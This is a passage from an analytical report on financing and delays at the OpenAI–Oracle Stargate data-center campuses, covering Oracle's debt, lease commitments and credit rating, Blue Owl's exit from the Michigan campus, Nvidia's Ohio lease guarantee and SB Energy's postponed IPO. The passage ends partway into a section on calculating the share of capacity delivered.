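Politics became a wider concern after the Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (6 November 2026) reports that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027, and links the discussion to victories by candidates who favour restrictions on data centers. Radar Digital is a small technology and marketing site, so this is fairly weak evidence of what OpenAI's executives were considering.

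In public, however, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC the same day that the company would keep investing to meet demand, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). She also spoke of building relationships with communities "so we can get the compute we need". OpenAI said it would stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when discussing future sites. Friar's remarks don't rule out a review, because OpenAI could keep expanding and still expect less new capacity to arrive in 2027.

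Neither account gives a figure in gigawatts, and a revision has only been discussed, so the dates in the table stay the same. On Epoch AI's dates, the seven sites add only 420 MW in 2027, all of it in Shackelford County, although some of Milam County could open early. A large cut to OpenAI's expectations for that year would therefore mostly have to come from computing that it rents elsewhere.

### Power, permits and equipment

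Delays in power supply are the best documented. The New Mexico campus lacks gas, the Shackelford County site depends entirely on its own engines, and the Saline Township site can't run at full load until DTE supplies the electricity. At each site, the builder could finish the halls on time and still not have enough power to run them.

Permits and local politics often cause power problems, so it helps to record the cause along with the problem. The New Mexico site lacks gas because of a land commissioner's refusal and an unfinished federal review. In Georgia, regulators objected to a power contract, not to the data center itself. Lordstown's local ban, by contrast, applies to data centers directly. These delays are harder to forecast than construction, because a builder can hire more crews to make up lost weeks but can't shorten a court case or a public hearing.

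So far, equipment has caused less documented delay at the six sites than any other factor. Oracle has expanded its fuel-cell order with Bloom to 2.8 GW, more than the New Mexico campus needs, so the delay there isn't due to a shortage of orders. The risk of an equipment delay is higher in Shackelford County. Oracle's agreement with VoltaGrid for its Texas data centers involves 2.3 GW of engines from INNIO, which called the order its largest ever. INNIO could easily fall behind on an order that size, though no company has reported that it has.

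The list of equipment delays may be short only because these projects are at an early stage. Most of Abilene's delay came after the building shells were finished, while crews fitted them out and Oracle installed the chips. Most of the other sites had not reached that stage when last observed. Their current dates include known delays from land, gas and permits, but late chips or cooling equipment could push them back further.

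## Oracle's borrowing and what it pays for

Late chips are a financial risk as well as a practical one. Oracle still has to install equipment for about 5.0 GW of IT power at its four unfinished Stargate campuses, in Shackelford County, Doña Ana County, Port Washington and Saline Township. That equipment would cost about $131 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks. Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 May, was $67.4 billion, so it has to raise much of the money elsewhere.

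### Bonds, leases and developers' loans

Oracle sells bonds and shares in its own name and spends most of the money on equipment. In June, Oracle (2026) reported that it had raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026 and expected to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027. The debt consisted of 14 series of bonds, the last due in 2066. The equity was preferred stock that pays 6.5% a year and converts into ordinary shares in January 2029.

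Oracle's audited annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), gives the purpose of the borrowed money only as "general corporate purposes", so outsiders can't tell which bonds paid for which campus. Capital expenditure, a better guide, rose from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion in a year, and Oracle attributes the increase mainly to its data centers. Other companies own the buildings at the Stargate sites, so most of what Oracle buys for them must be chips, servers and networks.

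Oracle's borrowing has become more expensive. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, from the capefearadvisors newsletter, which examines company filings, compares the bonds Oracle sold in September 2025 with bonds of the same length from February 2026. The rate on 30-year bonds rose from 5.95% to 6.70%, and 20-year and 40-year rates rose by similar amounts. Some of that increase may reflect higher interest rates in general rather than doubts about Oracle.

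Oracle has separately committed to lease buildings, mostly for 15 to 19 years, and many of them don't exist yet. Its commitments for leases that had not started were $100 billion in August 2025, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. They reached $248 billion three months later and $260 billion at the end of May 2026. The latest figure, for 31 August 2026, is $288 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap*.

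Bryant (2025), in *Oracle’s $248 Billion Rent is Next AI ‘Bombshell'*, pointed out that the $248 billion in lease commitments appeared in neither Oracle's earnings release nor its call with analysts. Oracle disclosed it a day later in the full quarterly report. Readers can find such figures by searching the note on leases for "additional lease commitments".

None of the $288 billion in lease commitments is on Oracle's balance sheet, because a company records a lease there only when the landlord makes the building available. Spread evenly over 15 to 19 years, the commitments come to between $15 billion and $19 billion a year. Oracle's leases cost $3.4 billion in fiscal 2026.

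Developers also borrow against Oracle's promise to pay rent. Usually a project company set up to own a single data center takes out the loan, and investors such as Blue Owl supply the rest of the money. The loan for the New Mexico campus is $18 billion. Oracle doesn't owe that money, but its rent will repay the loan, so adding the loan to Oracle's lease commitments would count the same dollars twice.

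Oracle's obligations aren't always separate from its landlords' debts. Oracle disclosed in its annual report that it had guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of borrowing by a landlord it didn't name. The debt was due in September 2026. If the landlord had failed to repay it, Oracle would have had to cover the lenders' losses up to the guaranteed amount.

### Signs of delivery in the accounts

Several lines in Oracle's accounts change when capacity moves from one stage to the next. The table gives the latest figures, either as of 31 August 2026 or for the three months ending on that date.

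| Line in the accounts | Latest figure | What a rise suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining performance obligations | $664 billion | Customers have signed contracts; nothing about delivery |
| Lease commitments not yet started | $288 billion | Oracle is signing leases faster than landlords are handing over buildings |
| Operating lease assets | $34.0 billion, up from $29.7 billion in May | Landlords have handed over buildings |
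| Capital expenditure | $28.5 billion | Oracle has paid for equipment, whether or not it is installed |
| Depreciation | $3.2 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier | Equipment has gone into use |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | $7.4 billion, up 121% in a year | Customers are paying for running capacity |

The last line is the closest measure of delivered capacity, because Oracle generally starts counting revenue from a cloud subscription on the day the customer can use the service. But every line covers all of Oracle's customers and sites, so the accounts can only show whether Oracle as a whole is delivering faster or slower. Finding out where the change happened requires a statement about a named campus.

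Oracle's remaining performance obligations stood at $638 billion at the end of May. Oracle expected to recognise 12% of that (about $77 billion) as revenue within a year, 34% (about $217 billion) in the following two years, another 34% in the two years after that, and the rest (about $128 billion) later. If the campuses run late, revenue moves into the later periods while the total stays the same. A fall in the 12% share would therefore be an early warning of delay, although a large new long-term contract would lower it too.

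Oracle also reports the capacity it delivers to all its AI customers. The total was over 1.2 GW in fiscal 2026, including close to 400 MW in the quarter to November 2025, according to ERP Today's *Oracle Loads Up on AI Infrastructure*. In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle delivered another 850 MW, with more than 300,000 AI chips.

Together that is at least 2.05 GW in 15 months. The 618 MW at Abilene is about 30% of that total, and the rest was outside the seven Stargate sites.

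### Cash flow and credit rating

Oracle's free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus its capital expenditure, was minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026. In the quarter to 31 August 2026, the latest it has reported, operations brought in $23.1 billion and capital expenditure was $28.5 billion, leaving free cash flow of minus $5.4 billion (Oracle, 2026).

Free cash flow was higher than in two of the previous four quarters, when it was minus $10.0 billion and minus $11.5 billion, only because the $23.1 billion included $11.4 billion that customers had paid far ahead of delivery. Without those prepayments, it would have been minus $16.8 billion, the lowest of the five quarters.

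Prepayments reduce the amount Oracle has to borrow from investors. In exchange, Oracle owes the customer computing capacity, and it records interest on part of the arrangement because accounting rules treat that part as a loan. Oracle had no such prepayments in fiscal 2024 or 2025 and $4.6 billion in fiscal 2026, so the $11.4 billion is a large change in how it pays for equipment.

Oracle's spending will probably stay high. In June, the company told investors to expect about $70 billion of capital expenditure in fiscal 2027 after deducting $20 billion to $25 billion of prepayments, capefearadvisors reports. The total before the deduction is up to $95 billion. Analysts had forecast about $72 billion, and Oracle's shares fell 10% in US trading after the results, according to the British investment platform ii (2026). Since the $70 billion is close to that forecast, some of the surprise may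 have come from equipment that customers pay for in advance. By the end of August, Oracle had spent 30% of the $95 billion and received about half of the expected prepayments.

Oracle has sold $20 billion of new shares, half of the roughly $40 billion it planned to raise in fiscal 2027. It doesn't expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026. Its borrowings fell from $129.5 billion to $125.3 billion over the summer. In November, Oracle announced that its current investment cycle was fully funded.

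On 9 July 2026, the credit-rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's rating by one step to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, with a stable outlook, according to the Chinese news report 界面新闻's *标普下调甲骨文信用评级至“BBB-”，称AI基础设施投资加大信用风险* (2026). S&P said it had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest. It now expects free cash flow of about minus $42 billion in fiscal 2027, a deficit nearly double its earlier forecast, according to Quirke's *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (2026).

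Another cut would take the rating into "junk", the range for riskier borrowers. According to 董 in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*, some funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds and would have to sell. Of the other two large agencies, Fitch rated Oracle BBB with a stable outlook in late 2025, while Moody's had a negative outlook.

### What a six-month delay costs

The July 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Oracle makes a rough estimate possible. It covers up to 4.5 GW and is worth more than $300 billion over five years:

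Revenue per gigawatt-year = $300 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 4.5 GW ≈ $13.3 billion

The New Mexico campus is due to have 1.75 GW of IT power. If all of it arrived six months late, Oracle would receive about $11.7 billion later than planned (1.75 GW × 0.5 years × $13.3 billion per GW per year).

This calculation depends on four assumptions:

- OpenAI pays for all 4.5 GW throughout five full years. If the $300 billion covers five calendar years in which the campuses open gradually, each gigawatt-year is worth more.
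- The 4.5 GW in the agreement means IT power, like the 1.75 GW.
- The whole campus is late by the same six months. In practice, some buildings would probably open before others.
- OpenAI's five years start when the capacity arrives. Oracle then gets the money late but doesn't lose it. If the contract has a fixed end date, the revenue is gone.

The $300 billion figure is uncertain. capefearadvisors searched Oracle's filings and found no value for its contract with OpenAI. The figure comes from the partners' September 2025 announcement, which doesn't describe the payment schedule.

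Oracle's recent results can be used to check the price. Oracle (2026) reported that cloud infrastructure revenue rose from $5.8 billion in the quarter to May 2026 to $7.4 billion in the next one, an increase of $6.4 billion at an annual rate. Oracle delivered roughly 300 MW in the earlier quarter and 850 MW in the later one. If deliveries were steady within each quarter, average running capacity was about 575 MW higher in the later quarter. The added revenue therefore works out at about $11 billion per gigawatt-year.

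The result is rough because some of the growth was unrelated to AI chips and some customers supplied their own chips. But it is close enough to $13.3 billion to suggest that the $300 billion covers about five full years of use.

A June 2025 filing suggests a lower price. In it, Oracle said it expected a cloud contract with an unnamed customer to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. If that revenue is for OpenAI's full 4.5 GW, the price would be only about $6.7 billion per gigawatt-year, and a six-month delay in New Mexico would defer about $6 billion in revenue. But the $30 billion may be for a first year in which much of the capacity has not yet been delivered. The recent results fit the higher price better.

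Deferred revenue is larger than Oracle's actual loss, since Oracle also avoids some costs while a campus is closed. It wouldn't have to pay for most of the power, for example. The costs that could continue are rent, interest and the aging of any chips it has already bought:

| Effect of six months' delay on 1.75 GW | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue deferred | $11.7 billion | $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year |
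| Rent | Up to $3.3 billion | The four campuses account for all $288 billion of lease commitments, spread over 15 years |
| Interest on equipment | $1.4 billion | Oracle has bought $45.5 billion of equipment with money borrowed at 6% |
| Value lost by idle equipment | $4.6 billion | The equipment loses its value evenly over five years |

The rent estimate is deliberately high. Oracle leases data centers for other customers too, so the true rent at the four Stargate campuses must be lower on average. The last two rows apply only if the equipment has arrived and cannot be used elsewhere. Oracle could send the chips to another campus or postpone the order, and it said in its annual report that it has some flexibility over when it spends.

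Some leases require the tenant to start paying rent when the building is ready, and others on a fixed date. Oracle's force majeure notice in New Mexico suggests that the company might have to pay before it can use the campus. If Oracle wins the right to delay those payments, the developer and its lenders will bear much of the cost of waiting.

If the delay lasted one to two years, which SemiAnalysis considered possible for the New Mexico campus, Oracle would defer between $23 billion and $47 billion. Even the lower figure is more than a third of its fiscal 2026 revenue.

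### Whether Oracle is overextended

Critics first point out that Oracle has committed to leases of 15 to 19 years, while its agreement with OpenAI lasts about five. If rent is the same every year and both start together, two-thirds of the rent on a 15-year lease falls due after OpenAI's contract has ended, as does nearly three-quarters of the rent on a 19-year lease. Oracle acknowledges the mismatch in its annual report and warns that it may be unable to re-let or reuse the space on acceptable terms.

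Oracle also depends heavily on one customer. S&P estimated that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in remaining performance obligations and called OpenAI a key credit risk. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) put OpenAI's share at about 45% of the newer total of $664 billion. Both shares come to roughly $300 billion, so they may both restate the announced value of the contract and don't confirm each other.

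Oracle's dependence on OpenAI is still mostly in the future. No customer accounted for 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI contributed less than $6.7 billion. At full capacity, the 4.5 GW agreement would bring in $60 billion a year, almost as much as Oracle earned from all its customers that year. If a large customer failed, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use the spare data centers for their own services. S&P considers Oracle less able to do so, according to 董.

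Dubitsky argues that Oracle's rating should be about six steps lower, deep into junk, because its debts are 9.3 times its earnings. CreditSights put the ratio at 2.8 in late 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from what each counts as debt, because future leases add far more to Oracle's obligations than its recent bond sales do. Koharki also thinks S&P was too generous (*S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, 2026), though he accepts that agencies can give companies time to prove a business model.

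In July, bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk than its rating implied, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 12 November, the annual cost of insuring that debt against default had risen to about 3% of the insured amount, from under 0.6% a year earlier, Dubitsky reports. Under the common assumption that lenders would recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, that price implies a default risk of about 5% a year. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge extra for taking on the risk.

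Dubitsky also cites reports that the New Mexico loan traded at 90 cents on the dollar. That price is worth following because it concerns one campus. It could reflect investors' doubts about Oracle, worries about the gas pipeline, or both.

Oracle's main reply is that its customers now pay for much of the hardware, either by prepaying for chips or by buying the chips themselves and giving them to Oracle to run. Oracle put the value of such hardware at $75 billion in June, and said in September that more than $30 billion of new AI contracts would not increase the amount of capital it plans to raise. For those contracts, the customer carries more of the risk that the chips lose value or that a campus opens late.

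Having customers prepay or supply their own equipment helps Oracle finance its new contracts, but this model probably doesn't cover most of the original OpenAI agreement. Oracle's remaining performance obligations rose from $138 billion to $455 billion between May and August 2025, the quarter in which the two companies announced their 4.5 GW deal. Oracle said the prepaid and customer-supplied model accounted for most of the growth in the two quarters from December 2025 to May 2026. Unless the companies have changed their terms, Oracle still has to finance much of the $131 billion of equipment for the four campuses. Even if all $75 billion were for those campuses, it would cover only 57% of the cost.

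Oracle also cites high demand. Nearly all of its AI chips were in use in the summer quarter, and it has reported that customers are renewing contracts at higher prices. Both facts make it more likely that another company would take over capacity that OpenAI gave up. But chips are scarce now, and most of Oracle's rent falls due in the 2030s, so renewals in 2026 don't show what a five-year-old chip will earn in 2033.

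Rent is a smaller part of the problem than it might appear from the $288 billion. By the same deliberately high estimate as before, Oracle's rent for the four campuses is at most $3.8 billion per gigawatt-year, less than 30% of what OpenAI is due to pay. After five years, Oracle could charge a new customer far less than OpenAI and still cover the rent, though it would also have to pay for power and staff, and for new chips if the old ones no longer attracted customers. The greater danger is that OpenAI stops paying early, while Oracle is still paying off the first set of chips.

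Oracle's operating income was 4.7 times its interest expense in the quarter to August, so it is not close to missing its interest payments. Its main bank credit line requires a broader measure of earnings to be at least three times net interest, which leaves Oracle room to borrow more before it reaches that limit. Within its software business, support alone has brought in between $19.5 billion and $19.8 billion in each of the last three fiscal years.

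The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether OpenAI can pay, which outsiders know little about. OpenAI doesn't publish audited accounts, and press reports in June said its stock-market listing had been delayed to 2027, according to 董. A listing would require it to disclose its cash position and probably more about its largest contracts. The most useful terms to know would be the length of the Oracle agreement, OpenAI's rights to cancel or reduce it, and whether OpenAI has prepaid for any of the chips.

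Oracle could settle a different part of the argument by publishing its profit on AI capacity. It currently reports cloud and software together, and the margin for the combined business fell from 64% to 59% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Oracle's managers told investors in June that margins on the new contracts were at least as good as on earlier ones, but didn't publish supporting figures. If AI capacity earns a healthy margin, negative cash flow is a temporary result of building quickly, but a thin margin would leave Oracle little to cover a delay or a lost customer, even with every campus full.

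Until either company discloses more, free cash flow excluding prepayments is the best available test. Oracle should now be receiving full quarters of revenue from the Abilene buildings it had delivered by September. If the deficit stays near $17 billion a quarter while deliveries slow, the critics' case becomes stronger. A smaller deficit would support Oracle's case only if deliveries kept pace, because Oracle can also reduce the deficit by buying fewer chips, which would leave the remaining campuses empty for longer.

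## Partners who joined, withdrew or gave guarantees

Oracle spends its own money mainly on equipment. The buildings depend on other companies, which decide separately whether to back each campus. Events in Michigan and Ohio show that a campus can still go ahead after an investor withdraws, and that a large guarantee doesn't mean a campus is almost finished.

### How a single campus gets its money

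The project company that owns a campus raises money from investors and lenders. The investors take the first losses if the project fails. If the company defaults, lenders can claim the building and its rent but generally not the developer's other assets, so they look closely at the lease. A long lease with a tenant that has a good credit rating lets the project company borrow most of the cost of a building before it is built.

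Equity can be a small part of a campus's cost. The Michigan campus costs $16 billion, and Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported in January that Bank of America was initially trying to raise $14 billion of debt for it. If the bank raised that amount, investors would need to supply $2 billion in equity, or one-eighth of the cost.

Whether a financing problem can stop construction depends on when it happens:

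- **Before investors commit.** The developer pays for land, design and early groundwork. It can still abandon the project fairly cheaply if no investor appears.
- **Between commitment and closing.** Closing is the point at which the contracts take effect and the lenders have to provide the money. Crews may already be at work, paid by the developer or a short-term loan, so a withdrawal can leave a half-built campus without funds.
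- **After closing.** Lenders release money as the work proceeds. An investor can sell its share but can't take its money back out of the building. Lenders can still withhold a payment if costs overrun or the developer breaks the loan's conditions, though they have a reason not to, because an unfinished data center is poor security.

An investor's change of mind can therefore stop construction before closing but generally not afterwards. Closing also covers only the building, not the chips.

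### Blue Owl's exit from Michigan

The Financial Times reported on 17 December 2025 that Blue Owl would not fund the campus in Saline Township because talks had stalled. Durán's *Oracle says Blue Owl won't fund its USD10b Michigan data centre* summarises the reported concerns as tougher lease and debt terms and the risk of delays at the site. The Financial Times also linked the tougher terms to lenders' unease about Oracle's rising debt.

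Oracle gave a different account the same day, saying that Related Digital, the developer, had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options", and that this wasn't Blue Owl. Final negotiations were "on schedule", according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025). Related Digital said it had selected an investor but didn't name it. Blackstone, a much larger investment firm, was in talks but had not signed.

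Both accounts could be true. If Blue Owl wanted terms that Related Digital wouldn't accept, one side could say talks had stalled and the other that it had picked a better offer.

An investor can also have good reasons to leave a project that still makes sense for its tenant. Suppose lenders charged one percentage point more on $14 billion of debt, adding $140 million a year in interest. That is about 1% of the roughly $13 billion a year OpenAI would pay Oracle for the campus's computing, at the price implied by their 2025 agreement. But unless the rent rose to cover it, the extra interest would reduce the annual return on a $2 billion equity investment by seven percentage points.

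Oracle's shares fell as much as 6% that day, although Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) described the Michigan project's financing as proceeding largely as expected. The shares had already lost about 40% in three months, so the drop probably reflected wider worries about Oracle as well as about the Michigan project.

Replacing Blue Owl involved some difficulty in raising debt. In late January, Blackstone was considering a loan in addition to its equity, even though other investors had balked at the risks, according to Bloomberg. This doesn't conflict with Oracle's December statement, which concerned only the equity.

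Related Digital and Blackstone announced on 24 April 2026 that they had secured the financing (Related Digital, 2026). Funds managed by PIMCO, a large bond investor, were the main lenders.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cost | $10 billion | $16 billion |
| Capacity | 1 GW | "More than a gigawatt" |
| Equity | Blue Owl out, Blackstone in talks | Related Digital and Blackstone funds |
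| Debt | Under negotiation | Long-term, fixed-rate debt led by PIMCO funds |
| Construction | Due to start in early 2026 | Under way |
| Completion | Full grid power due in December 2027 | "On schedule" for delivery to Oracle, with no date |

The reported cost rose by 60%, but Blue Owl's exit probably explains little of that. Six weeks after the exit, Bank of America was seeking more debt than the entire cost reported in December. One cost figure may also include items that the other omits, such as interest during construction. The December figure comes to $10.1 billion per gigawatt of IT power and the later one to $16.2 billion, compared with $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works in Epoch AI's cost model.

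No publicly announced completion date changed. Epoch AI saw groundwork for the first building in March, so crews were working before the companies announced the long-term financing in April. Neither Related Digital nor Oracle has said who paid for that work. The loan was not yet final when it was announced, because closing was still subject to "customary closing conditions".

Finding replacement money took just over four months from the report of Blue Owl's exit, with no announced delay to the site. This is good evidence that a campus can survive losing an investor before closing, but it is only one case. The replacement, Blackstone, manages more than $1.3 trillion, and a smaller developer, or one looking for money in a worse market, might not find such an investor.

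### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

At the Oracle sites, lenders rely on rent from Oracle, which still has an investment-grade credit rating. In Ohio, SB Energy is leasing the PORTS-Pike campus directly to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI doesn't have a credit rating that would satisfy the lenders, so Nvidia is backing part of the lease with its own credit.

Nvidia (2026) announced the guarantee on 17 August. It covers land, power and the building shell for the first 4.25 GW of IT power, and Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's total payments under the guarantee can't exceed $105 billion.

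The arrangement is a residual value guarantee, which Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares to the structure behind a car lease. If OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent, the process is as follows:

1. SB Energy looks for another tenant at the same price.
2. If it can't find one, it tries to sell the site.
3. Nvidia pays the difference between the lease's guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers.
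4. OpenAI has to reimburse Nvidia, according to the stock-market filing quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026).

If the guaranteed value were $10 billion, for example, and SB Energy recovered $7 billion from a new tenant, Nvidia would pay $3 billion. OpenAI would then owe Nvidia that $3 billion, but the debt would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

Nvidia's quarterly report limits the guarantee to "defined portions of lease and power payments". In practice, Nvidia is protecting SB Energy and its lenders against part of the loss if OpenAI stops paying. Dina's title sharply distinguishes guaranteeing the buildings from guaranteeing OpenAI, but the distinction is less clear in Nvidia's report.

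Nvidia isn't exposed to that loss yet. According to its quarterly report, the campus has nine phases, and the guarantee for each generally takes effect only when that phase's lease begins. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. Its exposure then shrinks as OpenAI pays rent, and the guarantees end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. By the time the last phase opens, OpenAI should have paid several years of rent on the first, so Nvidia's exposure may never reach $105 billion.

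The guarantee therefore doesn't pay for a building that SB Energy finishes late or never finishes. SB Energy and its lenders carry that risk until the building is ready for service. Lenders may be more willing to take the risk because they know the guarantee will follow, but they still have to agree to lend.

Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, reported that the financing structure for the Ohio campus was still undecided in August. SB Energy would decide how much equity to raise before seeking project loans and possibly selling bonds. On that evidence, the campus counts as contracted but not financed.

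The guarantee is also smaller than Nvidia first planned. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described support of up to $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day on such reports (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). By 14 August, the figure was below $120 billion. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* attributes the cut to investors' concerns about Nvidia's own risk.

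Nvidia's guarantee shrank mostly because it covers less of the campus. If the original $250 billion was for all 8 GW, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt. The final guarantee is about $25 billion per gigawatt, roughly a fifth less. Nvidia has an option to support the rest of the campus, which would bring its total to about $198 billion on the same terms.

If Nvidia doesn't use the option, OpenAI will have to find another guarantor, SiliconANGLE reported, citing SB Energy's listing documents. About 3.75 GW of the 8 GW lease therefore has no guarantor yet.

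### Is Nvidia underwriting its own sales?

Critics of the Ohio deal call it circular financing. Nvidia's guarantee helps SB Energy borrow, SB Energy uses the loan to build a campus reserved for Nvidia's equipment, and OpenAI then needs Nvidia's chips to fill it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said the first 4.25 GW could bring Nvidia up to $200 billion in revenue. If OpenAI can't get the campus without its supplier's help, those chip sales are weaker evidence of demand for AI.

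The State of AI, a commentary publication, also points out that Nvidia has to pay only after OpenAI has defaulted, when other AI companies might be short of money too and the campus would be hardest to rent out. The guarantee could therefore cost Nvidia the most when its other investments and commitments were also losing value. At the end of July, these included $99 billion of equity investments and $36 billion of commitments to AI cloud companies.

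Huang denied that the deal was circular, arguing that Nvidia was securing "long-lived infrastructure" that could hold several generations of its chips. The buildings could therefore be useful to another Nvidia customer if OpenAI left. Nvidia's quarterly report says that AI developers have plenty of demand but lack the credit ratings needed for long infrastructure contracts.

Nvidia can also afford a large loss. It earned $71.5 billion before tax in the quarter to 26 July 2026, so the full $105 billion would be about four and a half months of profit at that rate. Its profits would probably be lower if OpenAI failed, but the payments would be spread over separate leases.

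As critics say, a supplier's guarantee makes the Ohio lease a poor measure of independent demand. But it also makes the campus more likely to go ahead, because SB Energy can borrow more easily. The guarantee doesn't help OpenAI earn enough from the computers to keep paying rent for 20 years.

### SB Energy's postponed listing

SB Energy also needs equity. Besides the $500 million each from OpenAI and SoftBank, it obtained $800 million from the investment firm Ares in January 2026, OpenAI reported. Ares received redeemable preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares and which SB Energy may choose, or be required, to buy back. With Nvidia's $1.5 billion, these investments total $3.3 billion. By comparison, the Ohio power plant alone will cost $33 billion, according to Deutscher. SB Energy also sold its first high-yield bonds in May, and Milbank (2026) was one of the law firms involved.

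OpenAI received warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy shares at a set price. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports that SB Energy lost $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because the estimated value of its warrants changed, not because it spent that much cash. The warrants let OpenAI benefit if SB Energy, its landlord, succeeds, but SB Energy is also effectively giving its main tenant something back for signing.

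SB Energy filed publicly for a US stock-market listing on 1 September, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* gives the company's reported fundraising target as $5 billion to $7 billion. The listing slipped from September to the second half of October. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* then reported that the company might wait until 2027.

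SB Energy delayed its IPO after the banks could not find enough buyers at the price it wanted, according to a New York Times report cited by 卜 in *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑*. Investors doubted that a company with no data center in operation was worth $50 billion or more. OpenAI's finance chief joined a call to reassure them, but that didn't prevent the delay.

The market for such listings was also weak. 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026) reports that yields on some CoreWeave bonds had risen sharply and that Firmus, an Australian AI cloud company, had withdrawn its listing. SB Energy's delay therefore isn't evidence of a problem at a particular site.

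A rough calculation suggests the delay threatens the later phases in Ohio more than the first. At Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt, the building work for the first 800 MW would cost $9.6 billion. If lenders accepted one-eighth equity, as they may have in Michigan, SB Energy would need $1.2 billion, less than Nvidia's investment. The full 8 GW would need $12 billion of equity, more than the listing was meant to raise. Lenders may well ask for a larger share of equity from a company with no operating record, and these figures exclude the cost of the power plant.

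TechRepublic reports that Nvidia has committed $3 billion in two private transactions, twice the $1.5 billion announced in August. One of them appears to be a further $1.5 billion purchase at the listing price, so that money may also depend on SB Energy going public.

According to Quartr's summary of the listing documents, SB Energy has 8.8 GW of contracted IT power, of which 0.8 GW is under construction and none is operating. The 0.8 GW consists of 753 MW in Milam County and 50 MW at Cosmos, a campus for SoftBank. It does not include the first 800 MW in Ohio, where all 8 GW was still listed as not under construction.

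The Milam County figure is also 104 MW below Epoch AI's 857 MW. It indicates that the 1.2 GW in OpenAI's announcement was not IT power. Using it in place of Epoch AI's figure would lower the total for the seven Stargate sites from 6.7 to 6.6 GW. Renaissance Capital's copy of the prospectus lists Nvidia as guarantor only in Ohio, so its guarantee does not cover the lenders in Milam County.

### Lenders to the other Oracle campuses

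Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that banks led by JPMorgan and Japan's MUFG were arranging $38 billion of loans for the two Vantage campuses. About $23 billion was for Shackelford County and $15 billion for Port Washington, or $16 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt of IT power at each site. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the buildings, so loans of that size should be enough to complete them if costs stay close to the estimate.

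Investors have since become more cautious about Oracle-linked debt. 卜 attributes the discount of about 10% on the New Mexico loan partly to local opposition and the state's refusal of the pipeline route.

When a loan's trading price falls, whoever holds the loan takes the loss, and the project company loses no money. But the lower price can make the next loan more expensive, because an investor who can buy an existing Oracle-linked loan at a discount will want a similarly high return before lending to a new campus.

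The caution extends well beyond Oracle. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, cites a Financial Times report that at least 47 large US data-center projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026. Developers whose loans have already closed are partly protected from this growing caution. Ohio's later phases are more exposed because SB Energy still has to raise most of the money for them.

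### Signs that a site is in trouble

A change of investor rarely threatens a site after the financing has closed. Even before closing, it may do little harm if crews keep working and the tenant keeps its lease. The following signs are more worrying:

- Satellite images taken several months apart show no new work after an investor leaves.
- The tenant gives up its lease or lets another company take the site, as happened with the Abilene expansion.
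- The developer moves a building's completion date or removes a building from its plans.
- Lenders withhold money from a loan that has already closed, or the project company misses an interest payment.
- One campus's loan falls sharply while loans for other campuses with the same tenant hold their value.
- A guaranteed phase passes its planned opening date without its lease starting, which means that the guarantee has not started either.

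## Calculating the gap and comparing it with other builders

Oracle has confirmed delivering 618 MW of IT power at the seven Stargate sites, about 9% of what those sites should have when complete. Other choices of numerator and denominator give shares from under 4% to almost 13%, so a percentage is hard to interpret without both figures.

### The share delivered

The calculation is a division, with both figures in the same unit:

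Delivered share = delivered capacity ÷ announced capacity

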